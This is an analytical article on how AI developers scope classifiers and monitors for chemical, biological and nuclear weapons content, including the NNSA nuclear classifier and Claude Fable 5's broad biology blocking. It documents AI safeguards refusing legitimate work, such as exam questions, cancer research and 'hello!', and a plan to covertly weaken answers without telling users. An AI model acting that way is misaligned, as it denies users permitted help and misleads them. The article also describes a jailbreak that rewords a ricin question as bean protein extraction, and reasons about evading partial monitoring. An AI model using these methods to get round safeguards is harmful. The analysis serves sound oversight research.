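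The April wording also shows that the blocking was meant to be narrow. "Non-dual-use" content has hardly any purpose except a weapon, and "high-priority" narrows it further. Anthropic appears to use classifiers to block a small core of chemical-weapons content and monitors to watch for misuse more widely. If the classifiers keep to that scope, they barely affect most chemists. But an attacker who asks only dual-use questions may get answers, and the company has to notice the pattern afterwards.

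The Sonnet 4.5 filters also caused problems for people who work in neither field. Anthropic warned that the filters could be triggered by long, complicated instructions or by encoded text, including the strings of letters and digits that programmers use to label versions of their code. Attackers hide requests in encoded text, so the company trains its classifiers to treat text that looks encoded as suspicious. Affected users could switch to Claude Sonnet 4, which had different safety measures, and developers could program their applications to switch automatically. Researchers with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption.

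### Why the boundary is hard to draw for chemists

Chemical weapons share their ingredients, reactions and effects with ordinary industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans them, therefore defines them by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use, such as farming, medicine or manufacturing, and the amount held fits that use. Inspectors can check this by visiting a factory, but a classifier has only the text of a conversation, in which anyone can claim a legitimate purpose.

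Organophosphate insecticides harm the body in the same basic way as nerve agents, by blocking an enzyme that nerves need to switch off their signals. A toxicologist who studies these pesticides may ask how strongly a compound blocks the enzyme, how quickly it passes through skin and which antidote helps a poisoned farm worker. An attacker might want the first two answers, but a classifier that stops them would also hinder a poison center, where a delayed answer could harm a patient.

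Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use large quantities of it to make plastics and foams. To place alarms and plan an evacuation, a safety engineer at a plant that uses it has to estimate how far a leak would travel and what concentration would injure people. Someone planning a deliberate release would want the same estimate. Phosgene is well known and its industrial use is legal, so a list of forbidden chemicals would not distinguish the engineer from the attacker.

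Medicinal chemistry is harder still, because many of the molecules are new. Some of the earliest cancer drugs came from nitrogen mustards, close relatives of mustard gas, and doctors still prescribe drugs from that family. A chemist developing such a drug asks how to make it more potent, purify it and produce it in larger amounts. The example rules from Sharma and colleagues forbid purifying and scaling up restricted chemicals, but these are routine steps in making any drug. The classifier therefore has to go by the molecule, and a new molecule isn't on any list. The harmless examples are all everyday or school chemistry, so most professional chemistry falls between them and the forbidden examples. The full rules are longer and may deal with some of it.

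Attackers can use this middle ground too. In the test of the prototype, one attacker reworded a question about extracting ricin as one about extracting protein from beans. Sharma and colleagues attributed many such successes more to flawed grading than to a failure of the classifiers, since an answer about harmless protein could still earn points. But a classifier strict enough to block the reworded question would also block food scientists who ask it in their normal work.

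Blocking only content with no legitimate use avoids most of these conflicts. It does not interfere with the work of toxicologists, engineers and drug chemists, but it leaves some useful steps toward a weapon available. Anthropic went further when it diverted toxicology and molecular design questions from Claude Fable 5.

### The 2026 thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

The third version of Anthropic's policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and replaced the CBRN thresholds with two for chemical and biological weapons. The Mythos Preview card gives their wording. CB-1 concerns known weapons, and a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical "and/or" biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-2 concerns stronger actors, such as moderately resourced teams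 with expert support, and novel weapons whose damages could go "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

The "and/or" wording means that help with either chemical or biological weapons is enough for CB-1. The old policy left readers to infer that one domain was enough. The new category is smaller, but biology alone can still trigger safeguards for all of it.

How much chemistry the thresholds cover depends on the definition of "catastrophic". In a footnote to the card, Anthropic explains that its policy generally uses the word for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. For legal purposes it uses a much lower bar, which includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths. The difference matters most for chemical weapons. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured many more, and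 a better-executed attack could easily have killed more than 50 without destabilizing the world. Chemical weapons clearly belong in the category under the legal definition, but only very large attacks would meet the policy's usual one.

CB-2 is even harder to apply to chemistry. Chemical agents do not spread like an infection, so a chemical attack with consequences far beyond those of COVID-19 would need an enormous quantity of material or a mechanism unlike that of any past weapon. The threshold names both domains, but in practice it is mostly about biology.

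Anthropic soon found the wording of CB-2 too loose for another reason. It conceded in the Mythos Preview card that, under a literal reading, many models already gave expert teams "significant help" simply by making them more productive. The company meant much greater help, closer to constant access to a world-leading expert. According to the policy history, Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons on May 26, 2026, to match the threat it was concerned about.

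Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds without stating a reason. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post that introduced the new policy, explains at length why the company changed its commitments but does not discuss the two missing domains. GovAI's researchers found no explanation in the policy itself, and suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. That is plausible for radiological weapons, whose effects are local, but less so for nuclear weapons, which could clearly cause such harm. A better reason for dropping nuclear weapons might be that a novice with a chatbot would still lack enriched uranium or plutonium.

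Anthropic still showed interest in the two domains. The Opus 4.6 card, published the same month as the new policy, continued to describe the company's testing partnership with the US nuclear agency. In April, Anthropic reported that outside groups, including government bodies, had tested Mythos Preview in areas that included all of CBRN.

### How much chemical evidence stands behind the chemical half

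When Anthropic adopted the new thresholds, it had published almost nothing about what its models could do in chemistry. Like the Opus 4 card, the Opus 4.6 card includes no chemical results from Anthropic or the partners it relied on, though those partners may have given the company good evidence privately.

This changed with Mythos Preview, when Anthropic asked two experts in defense against chemical weapons, both with deep knowledge of how such weapons are made, to probe the model's ability to help with known and novel agents. Anthropic summarizes their qualitative findings in one sentence, saying that they matched those of the biology experts. The biology experts considered the model very good at drawing together published knowledge but weak at tasks that needed new approaches. It overcomplicated its plans and was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones.

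The same card has much more evidence on biology, including expert probing, trials in which biology PhDs worked with the model, a trial on the laboratory protocol for a difficult virus and several automated tests. In one automated test, on designing biological sequences, the model came close to leading human experts. Chemistry had no trial that compared people who used the model with people who did not. Two experts can recognize a dangerous answer without being able to measure how much a novice gains from it.

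Anthropic did not claim certainty about CB-1 even with all the biological evidence. It wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview passed the threshold, and applied strong classifiers anyway. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2. For later models the company kept the same two-part question:

- In May 2026 Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.8 for chemical and biological weapons together and concluded that it did not advance beyond the company's most capable model.
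- In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, Anthropic considered the help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons to be limited. It was less sure how far the model might speed up people who already had the expertise.
- In the card for *Claude Fable 5* and Claude Mythos 5, also from June, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It called the second judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models, because Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

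All three conclusions assess chemistry and biology together, so a reader cannot tell whether the chemical risk alone would have led to the same result. The number of chemical experts remained small. Three gave feedback on how useful a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, would be for chemical weapons.

Thin evidence is a weaker objection to Anthropic's chemical classifiers than it may seem. If a filter blocks only material with no legitimate use, it has almost no effect on honest chemists even if the developer has misjudged the size of the risk, so the concern of two experts is reason enough to install it. The same evidence would not justify a filter that blocked pesticide toxicology. The more a filter blocks, the more a developer should be able to show about what its model adds to an attacker's abilities in that domain.

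### OpenAI's biological and chemical category

OpenAI narrowed its category ten months before Anthropic did. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked CBRN as a single risk. The second version, from April 2025, has a tracked category for biological and chemical risks and moves nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research categories. A tracked category has capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one must have matching safeguards. In a research category, OpenAI studies the threat but sets no threshold, so no test result can trigger safeguards. OpenAI did say where it had moved nuclear and radiological risks, whereas Anthropic's new thresholds omit them.

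A model reaches the High threshold in the biological and chemical category if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. As with CB-1, either domain is enough. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High in this category. The company called this a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Although OpenAI described the uncertainty in terms of biology, the classification also applied to chemistry.

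OpenAI's filter was narrower than the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear category. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2025 description of a two-tier system, in which the first tier "determines whether or not the content is related to biology". Only content related to biology goes on to the second tier, which is slower and uses more compute, so a question about chemistry alone should never reach it. Anthropic's position in May 2025 was similar. Anthropic describes the classifiers other companies adopted in this period as "bioweapon-related".

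The first tier's topic check also does not sort chemical questions by danger. A pesticide toxicologist might ask how an organophosphate affects a farm worker's nerves. That is arguably a question about biology, so the conversation might go to the second tier, which would presumably clear it. A more dangerous question, about how to make a related compound, might look like pure chemistry and go straight through. OpenAI's other protections, such as refusal training, would then have to deal with it.

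Cunningham and colleagues explain that the first stage of Anthropic's classifiers looks for jailbreak attempts rather than for a particular subject. This makes it easier to cover several domains with one system, because nobody has to define where biology ends. It also makes the scope harder for outsiders to see than it would be with a check for a named topic.

### Google DeepMind and the European Union

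Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, widened its category from one domain to four during the period when OpenAI narrowed its own from four to two. The first version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, had thresholds for biology. The February 2025 version replaced them with a CBRN threshold, which a model reaches if it gives people with few resources substantial help toward a mass-casualty attack. The companies were looking at broadly similar models, so the differences probably reflect how each manages risk more than any disagreement about chemistry.

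The wider threshold allows safeguards to differ between domains. When a model reaches it, Google DeepMind has to develop safeguards aimed at the dangerous capability and make a documented argument, called a safety case, that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the evidence is about virology, the company could build a filter for virology and argue that nerve agents need nothing beyond refusal training. But it would have to make that argument to its own reviewers, because the threshold mentions chemical weapons. A developer therefore has more to explain under a four-domain threshold than under a two-domain one, even if it builds the same filter under both.

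The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also keeps the four domains together. According to GovAI, the code's safety and security chapter spells out what the EU's AI Act requires of developers. Signing the code is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed. CBRN is one of four risks that every signatory to the chapter must assess for its most capable models. The code's definition of CBRN risk includes accidents as well as attacks, and help at any stage from designing a weapon to using it.

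For each such risk, the signatory has to work out how harm could occur, decide whether the level of risk is acceptable and reduce it if not. The code doesn't require the same classifier for chemistry as for biology. A company that found a serious biological risk and a minor nuclear one could block the first and only monitor the second. It would still have to assess nuclear and radiological risks even if its own policy no longer had a threshold for them. Anthropic covers its legal requirements in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and the bar of 50 deaths comes from that document. The company may therefore still have to assess the risk of a chemical attack too small to count as catastrophic under its voluntary policy.

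## Nuclear and radiological topics: a separate classifier built with the US government

Private companies are less able to judge nuclear risks than chemical or biological ones, because governments keep much of the relevant knowledge secret. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had left nuclear and radiological testing to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). On August 21, 2025, three months after activating ASL-3, the company announced that it had also developed a nuclear classifier with the NNSA and the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Anthropic thus added a safeguard for nuclear weapons without any published finding that Claude had become dangerous in that domain. The classifier monitored conversations without blocking answers, so its mistakes disrupted legitimate users less than those of the biology classifiers did.

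### From government testing to a classifier

NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment, trying to draw dangerous answers out of them. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the agency tested in a pilot program. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings because the testing was sensitive, but it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations that could run their own tests.

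The NNSA used this testing to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a nuclear weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the indicators with Anthropic, whose policy and safeguards teams used them to build a classifier that could label queries in real time. Anthropic published neither the indicators nor a description of how the classifier applies them.

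The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts. Anthropic generated these prompts, some concerning and some harmless, from examples the NNSA supplied. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

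Anthropic could hire firms such as Deloitte and SecureBio for its biology tests, but few people outside government could write a reliable list of signs that someone is working on a nuclear weapon. The NNSA supplied those indicators. Because it also supplied the example prompts and checked the results, the test measures only how well the classifier reproduces the agency's judgment, which outsiders have no way to assess.

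### Monitoring a share of conversations

Anthropic called the classifier an "experimental addition" to its safeguards and said it was "monitoring a percentage of Claude traffic", without giving the percentage. The company presented the classifier as part of its broader system for identifying misuse and did not describe it as part of the ASL-3 blocking system. It mentioned its Responsible Scaling Policy only as further reading.

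Some journalists nevertheless wrote that the classifier blocks conversations. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) said that it could "block" concerning ones and gave building nuclear reactors as an example, although the indicators are supposed to treat nuclear energy as a harmless subject. Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*, also wrote of blocking. Anthropic's announcement does not use the word, but it compares the classifier to a spam filter and warns that an overcautious AI system "might refuse legitimate nuclear engineering coursework", which probably explains the misunderstanding.

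A flag does not stop the answer, but Anthropic may then examine the conversation more closely. The company did not say what happens to a user's account when a review confirms the concern.

Monitoring only part of the traffic is a more serious weakness against an attacker who needs one conversation than against one who needs many. If the monitor read a random 10% of conversations (an invented figure) and recognized 94.8% of the harmful ones it read, as it did in testing, it would have about a 9.5% chance of catching any single harmful conversation. Someone who needed 30 such conversations would have about a 95% chance of being caught at least once. This calculation overstates the chance of detection because it treats conversations as independent, whereas a disguise that fools the classifier once will probably fool it again. The alert could also come after the attacker has the important answers.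 Still, a partial monitor can be useful against a long project even if it misses most isolated questions.

### What the test results show

In preliminary testing, the classifier labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, mislabeled the other 5.2% as benign, and flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described the 5.2% as harmless conversations labeled harmful, but later corrected the error.

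Anthropic took the absence of false positives to suggest that the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions". Whether the test supports that depends on how many harmless prompts it included. Anthropic did not report that number, but the published rates allow an estimate of the harmless share. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the 3.8% of all prompts that the classifier got wrong are the same prompts as the 5.2% of harmful ones that it missed. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 gives about 0.73, so roughly 73% of the test prompts were harmful and 27% were harmless.

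The total number of prompts is less certain. Anthropic spoke of "hundreds", and FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* says there were more than 300, without specifying whether all of them counted toward the published scores. A total above 300 is compatible with those scores. For example, all three published percentages would result if the test had 316 prompts and the classifier missed 12 of 231 harmful ones, though other combinations would also fit. If the total was 300, about 80 prompts were harmless.

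The classifier made no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts, but its true false-positive rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the classifier would get through 80 such prompts without a mistake about 45% of the time. By the rule of three, when a test produces no errors in *n* independent trials, the upper limit of the true error rate is about 3 divided by *n*, at 95% confidence. Here that limit is 3/80, or about 3.7%.

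This limit matters because harmful conversations are far rarer among real users than they were in the test. If the monitor screened 10,000 legitimate conversations about nuclear topics and 10 harmful ones, a false-positive rate of 3.7% would produce 370 false alerts alongside nine or ten correct ones, so about 97% of its alerts would be false. The true rate may be much lower, but a test with 80 harmless prompts cannot distinguish a monitor that would produce hundreds of false alerts from one that would produce almost none. Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false positives to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

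The same rarity makes the overall accuracy of 96.2% hard to interpret, because a monitor that never flagged anything in the imagined traffic would be 99.9% accurate while missing everything it was meant to catch.

The rule of three is also valid only if the test prompts resemble what users really ask, and these did not. Anthropic acknowledged that its synthetic data provided "clear examples" of harmful and harmless exchanges, while real traffic was more complex. The repeated refinement could also have inflated the scores if Anthropic adjusted the classifier using some of the prompts it later tested it on. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether the final test used new prompts. Axios reports that the company used synthetic prompts for both training and testing, which does not settle the question.

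### Errors in real conversations

The classifier produced false positives on real traffic, though it had produced none in the test. Events in the Middle East had drawn public attention to nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic concluded that these were harmless. It did not disclose their number or their share of all flagged conversations, so nobody outside the company can calculate a false-positive rate for real use.

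Anthropic caught these errors with a method it calls hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The added context made it clear that people were discussing current events. One person asking how close a country is to having enough uranium for a bomb could look suspicious, but if many people ask similar questions in the same week, they are probably reading the same headlines.

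The method may work less well for specialists. People following the news make similar harmless requests at the same time, but a fuel engineer with an unusual question about enrichment may be the only person asking it that month. Other flagged conversations would then provide little context, unless they came from the same engineer. Anthropic's example shows that a second review can correct many similar mistakes made at the same time, but not how well it corrects isolated ones.

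A classifier that blocks responses would have denied answers to people asking about the news before anyone could make this comparison and correct the mistake.

Anthropic cited an unplanned test as evidence that the classifier also caught what it should. Some of its red-teamers, who did not know the classifier was running, sent deliberately concerning prompts during routine work, and the classifier flagged them. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because nobody wrote these prompts with the classifier in mind. But Anthropic did not say how many prompts there were, whether the classifier missed any or how hard the testers had tried to disguise them. The company reported no case of a real user trying to develop a weapon.

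### Doubts about the approach

The NNSA could share only what its secrecy rules allowed. If a sign of weapons work is classified, it cannot be on the list Anthropic received, so the classifier may miss conversations that only an expert with a security clearance would recognize as dangerous. This gap probably matters little for novices, who would have to start with basic steps that are already public. It matters more for a state weapons program, which would ask about the details governments try hardest to hide.

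The public also cannot tell how much danger there was to guard against, because the NNSA's findings about Claude are secret. The agency's testers may have found a serious problem, or the two organizations may have been preparing for more capable models. Either would be a reasonable motive for building a monitor that does not withhold answers.

Some critics object to the way AI developers set their own limits. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper published four months before the classifier, refers in its subtitle to a "self-fulfilling prophecy of weakened AI risk thresholds". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published safety goals for nuclear power plants in 1983, but Anthropic set no comparable goal for the classifier in its announcement. Anthropic wrote that the classifier "appears to strike the right balance" between caution and permissiveness, but did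 not say how many missed attacks or false alarms would have been too many.

### Later use

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. In its announcement, Anthropic did not name any developer that had agreed to do so.

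In early 2026, a political dispute put the partnership in doubt. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to operate weapons without human involvement, while the Defense Department demanded unrestricted use for every lawful purpose. President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's technology within six months. In *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, Salem (2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology, but she does not say what this meant for the classifier.

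The order concerned what agencies use, and Anthropic runs the classifier itself, so the company could presumably have kept it running. Updating it would be harder without the NNSA, because the indicators came from the agency's testing of earlier Claude models. That April, Anthropic reported government testing of Claude Mythos Preview, so some official testing seems to have continued, though not necessarily by the NNSA.

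Anthropic's later documents give no sign that the nuclear classifier began blocking requests. Anthropic aimed the filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5 at "extended, end-to-end CBRN workflows", but by June 2026 it described the ASL-3 blocking classifiers on all its recent frontier models as a defense against harmful chemical and biological use. It added new classifiers to Claude Fable 5 for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work that could speed up frontier AI development. Nuclear topics are in neither group. The nuclear monitor may still have been running, because both groups include only classifiers that block or divert requests.

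Anthropic also made no visible use of nuclear evidence in its formal assessments. When it explained in February 2026 why Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the CBRN-4 threshold, it gave only biological reasons. The internal teams that assessed the model's dangerous capabilities covered biology, cybersecurity and "Takeoff Intel", but none covered nuclear weapons. That same month, the company's new policy dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its thresholds.

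### Dirty bombs and other radiological weapons

It is unclear whether the classifier covers radiological weapons. Anthropic's announcement refers only to nuclear weapons. Salem wrote that the effort would keep AI systems from giving users the information to build a dirty bomb, but she did not attribute this to Anthropic or the NNSA. The NNSA had tested Claude for both nuclear and radiological risks, so its list may include some radiological indicators.

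A list written for nuclear weapons would probably miss much of the radiological threat. Someone building a nuclear weapon has to ask about enriching uranium or making plutonium explode. A dirty bomb needs neither, so its maker would more likely ask where to find strong radioactive sources and how to handle them. Hospital physicists ask about the same things when they replace a source in a radiotherapy machine, as do industrial radiographers when they transport one between building sites.

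This overlap would also make a radiological classifier hard to test. The harmless examples would have to include many routine questions from hospitals and industry about moving, shielding and disposing of radioactive sources, because an attacker's questions would most resemble those. The published account of the nuclear classifier lists medicine among the harmless subjects but does not give the number of test prompts, if any, about it.

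### Reactor engineers, hospitals and students

Anthropic's accounts of the classifier include no measurement of its effect on people who work with nuclear technology. The company gives no separate error rates for reactor engineering, nuclear medicine or coursework, and its only concrete example of a false positive involves the news. Its claim that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions is based on the synthetic test, which used perhaps 80 harmless prompts to represent all such discussions.

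Some legitimate work is much closer to the boundary than the rest. A reactor engineer may need to calculate whether an arrangement of fuel can sustain a chain reaction, and a weapons designer makes a related calculation. Hospitals use technetium-99m for millions of scans, and some producers long made its parent isotope from highly enriched uranium, which can also fuel a bomb. A physicist might ask Claude to update an old program that simulates shock waves in metal, and such a program can help design armor or a nuclear warhead. Students estimate the critical mass of uranium as an exercise.

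Arms-control inspectors may be the legitimate users most likely to be flagged. Their job is to recognize the signs of a hidden weapons program, so they would naturally ask about many of the things on the NNSA's list. A classifier could follow the list correctly and still flag an inspector who is doing legitimate work.

Anthropic could measure much of this without access to secrets. It tested its biology classifier on exam questions, and it could run a similar nuclear test with questions drawn from reactor-physics textbooks, medical-physics exams and published inspection manuals. These sources are already public, so the NNSA would have little to check. A few thousand such questions would give far more information about false positives than the original test could.

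## Claude Fable 5 in 2026: the cost of blocking almost all biology

Anthropic's nuclear classifier left every answer in place, so its mistakes did little harm to legitimate users. But when the company released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on June 9, 2026, it diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. This is the best-documented case of over-blocking, because Anthropic explained the decision and outside testers measured its effects. The over-blocking was mainly in biology, where Anthropic went from blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons to blocking nearly the whole field. The new classifiers also covered much of chemistry, but they did not target nuclear or radiological topics.

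### Why Anthropic blocked so much

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that it was no longer certain its narrow bioweapons classifiers were enough. It was concerned that well-resourced attackers might use the model for dangerous biological research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. Its example came from gene therapy, which uses small viruses to carry genes into patients' cells. The model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, and without special training it did better than sophisticated AI models built for work on proteins. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

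Anthropic's system card describes a more direct sign of the ability the company feared. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with a language-model specialist to plan a defense of crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the six teams had expertise in plant disease. After 16 hours with Mythos 5, two of the three teams without that expertise had produced better plans than any team with it. The result suggests that Mythos 5 can make up for missing specialist knowledge, which is what the CB-2 threshold is about, but six teams are too few to settle much, and no team worked without the model for comparison.

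None of this evidence concerns schoolwork or blood tests. Anthropic blocked questions on those subjects because it did not yet have a classifier that could reliably distinguish them from dangerous research. In its August post on the safeguards, Anthropic said the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

That is a reasonable argument for a temporary measure. Biologists would have had to use an older model anyway if the launch had been delayed, and launching with the block let programmers and lawyers use the new one. But the argument weakens the longer the block lasts, and it depends on users knowing how much is blocked. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said that "some benign requests" might be blocked at first. Anthropic was more candid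 in its launch announcement, where it wrote that Fable 5 would hand over "most requests related to biology and chemistry" to another model. In August the company wrote that it had intentionally launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked".

### How much of chemistry the classifiers covered

Anthropic treated biology and chemistry as one area in its new classifiers, but its launch announcement argued for the wider block on the basis of biology. It also had evidence on chemistry from a test of Mythos 5, in which seven chemists with doctorates worked on a scenario with the model and three worked with only the internet. Its tests of Mythos Preview had lacked this kind of comparison. The chemists with the model did significantly better, and the overall uplift was moderate. Experts who probed the model separately rated its help at or near specialist level, higher than the median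 rating in biology.

The model also made arithmetic mistakes, could not reliably write molecules in standard notation and presented invented quantities as confidently as sourced ones. The control group had only three people, but Anthropic still had grounds for some chemical safeguards, independent of the biology results. But it did not connect these findings to the breadth of the block. The same document described the new classifiers as restricting "frontier research capabilities in biology", so it is unclear why they also had to block most of chemistry.

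Outside tests suggest that the chemical part of the block was large. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports results from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 had refused. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%. Only about a tenth of the questions are on biology, and the rest are on physics and chemistry. Refusing every biology question would have lowered the score by about 10 percentage points, but it fell by almost 38. Chemistry refusals probably account for most of the remaining drop.

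### Fallback in practice

When the classifiers flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5, and the user saw a notice about the switch. By August, Claude Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 for flagged biology requests. Developers using Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface (API) got an answer from another model only if they had set up a fallback. Otherwise, they received only a code giving the category of the refusal.

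According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a conversation stays with Opus after a switch until the user changes the model back. Changing back may trigger another switch, because the flagged question is still part of the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation until they edit the request or send it to another model.

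The classifiers also scan files, search results and anything Claude has stored in memory about the user. A hospital administrator who uploads a patient's records and asks for help with the schedule could therefore trigger a switch even if their message doesn't mention medicine.

Anthropic also charges users for biology requests that Fable 5 refuses, even when the refusal comes before any output. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Anthropic does not charge for cybersecurity requests refused before any output. It justifies the difference by saying that biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but it does not publish the rates. If Opus answers the refused request, the user also pays for that answer at Opus prices.

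Fallback still spares users much of the loss that a refusal would cause. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, Fable 5 ranked second on GPQA Diamond in Vals AI's ranking, but it ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. Fallback looks especially good on exam questions because they have short answers that both models often get right.

The safeguards may hurt performance more on long tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* also covers Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended computer tasks, where the safeguards affected about 35% of the tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. Some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty, since the two groups contain different tasks.

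The loss is probably greatest in original research. Anthropic reported that in blind comparisons its scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos 5 to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. It also said that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. These are the developer's own claims, and a preferred hypothesis may still be wrong. If the claims are roughly right, a drug researcher who gets an Opus answer instead gets much less help. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported the drug-design claims and also that Fable 5 would divert questions about biological and chemical research.

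### What "under 5% of sessions" means

Anthropic estimated at launch that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can include many requests and counts as flagged if even one triggers a switch, so the share of flagged requests could be much lower. The estimate also covers every subject, including cybersecurity, so it is a poor measure of the classifiers' accuracy in biology. Because they flagged almost all biology, the low figure mainly reflects how few sessions involved it.

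If 1% of all requests are about biology, and a classifier blocks all of them and nothing else, the overall block rate is 1%, but a biologist who asks only about biology has every request blocked. An average over all users helps estimate how many people will complain, but it can't show whether one profession can still use the product.

Outside testers saw the same gap. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology questions.

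Two much smaller percentages are easy to mistake for Fable 5's false-positive rate in biology, but neither measures it. The 0.05% in some press reports appears to be the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on Claude Sonnet 4.5, months before Anthropic released Fable 5 with its much broader rules. The other figure, 0.03% of traffic, is Anthropic's estimate for a separate Fable 5 safeguard against the development of competing AI models, according to the original system card passage quoted by Willison (2026).

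### What scientists reported

Complaints began within a day of the launch. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quotes Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation. Famulare used Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and reported that the first message of essentially every session on his account triggered a switch to Opus 4.8. In one session he had typed only "hello!". He had ruled out program files and the results of other tools as the cause. Stored information about his work might explain the switch, since the classifiers also read Claude's memory, but he does not mention memory.

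Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, complained on X that the word "cancer" counted as a biosecurity risk. Cancer research may well fall within the area Anthropic chose to block, so his example shows how broad that area was, while Famulare's looks more like a malfunction.

Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, made a third widely quoted complaint in a sarcastic post about a model that would not help with "AI for cancer". He was attacking the separate restriction on AI development, as *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) makes clear, although in the pharmaphorum article his remark appears to be about the biology safeguards. Anthropic had planned to weaken Fable 5's answers on AI development without telling the user, but after a day of criticism it changed the policy so that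 users would see when the restriction applied. The biology safeguards had notified users from the start.

Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Claburn that they were too stringent and said the company was working to reduce false positives in biological research.

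These accounts cannot show how often requests triggered the classifiers, because people whose requests went through had no reason to post about it. The classifiers also changed soon after launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch the day after launch but got a normal answer soon afterwards.

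### A test with 120 exam questions

An anonymous tester tried to measure the problem more systematically. The write-up, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, has no journal or institutional backing, but it describes the method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. The tester gave Fable 5 each question in a separate Claude Code session, with an instruction to reply with only a letter, and then put the same questions to Opus 4.8.

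| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | Blocked on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0 |
| All subjects | 43 of 120 | 0 |

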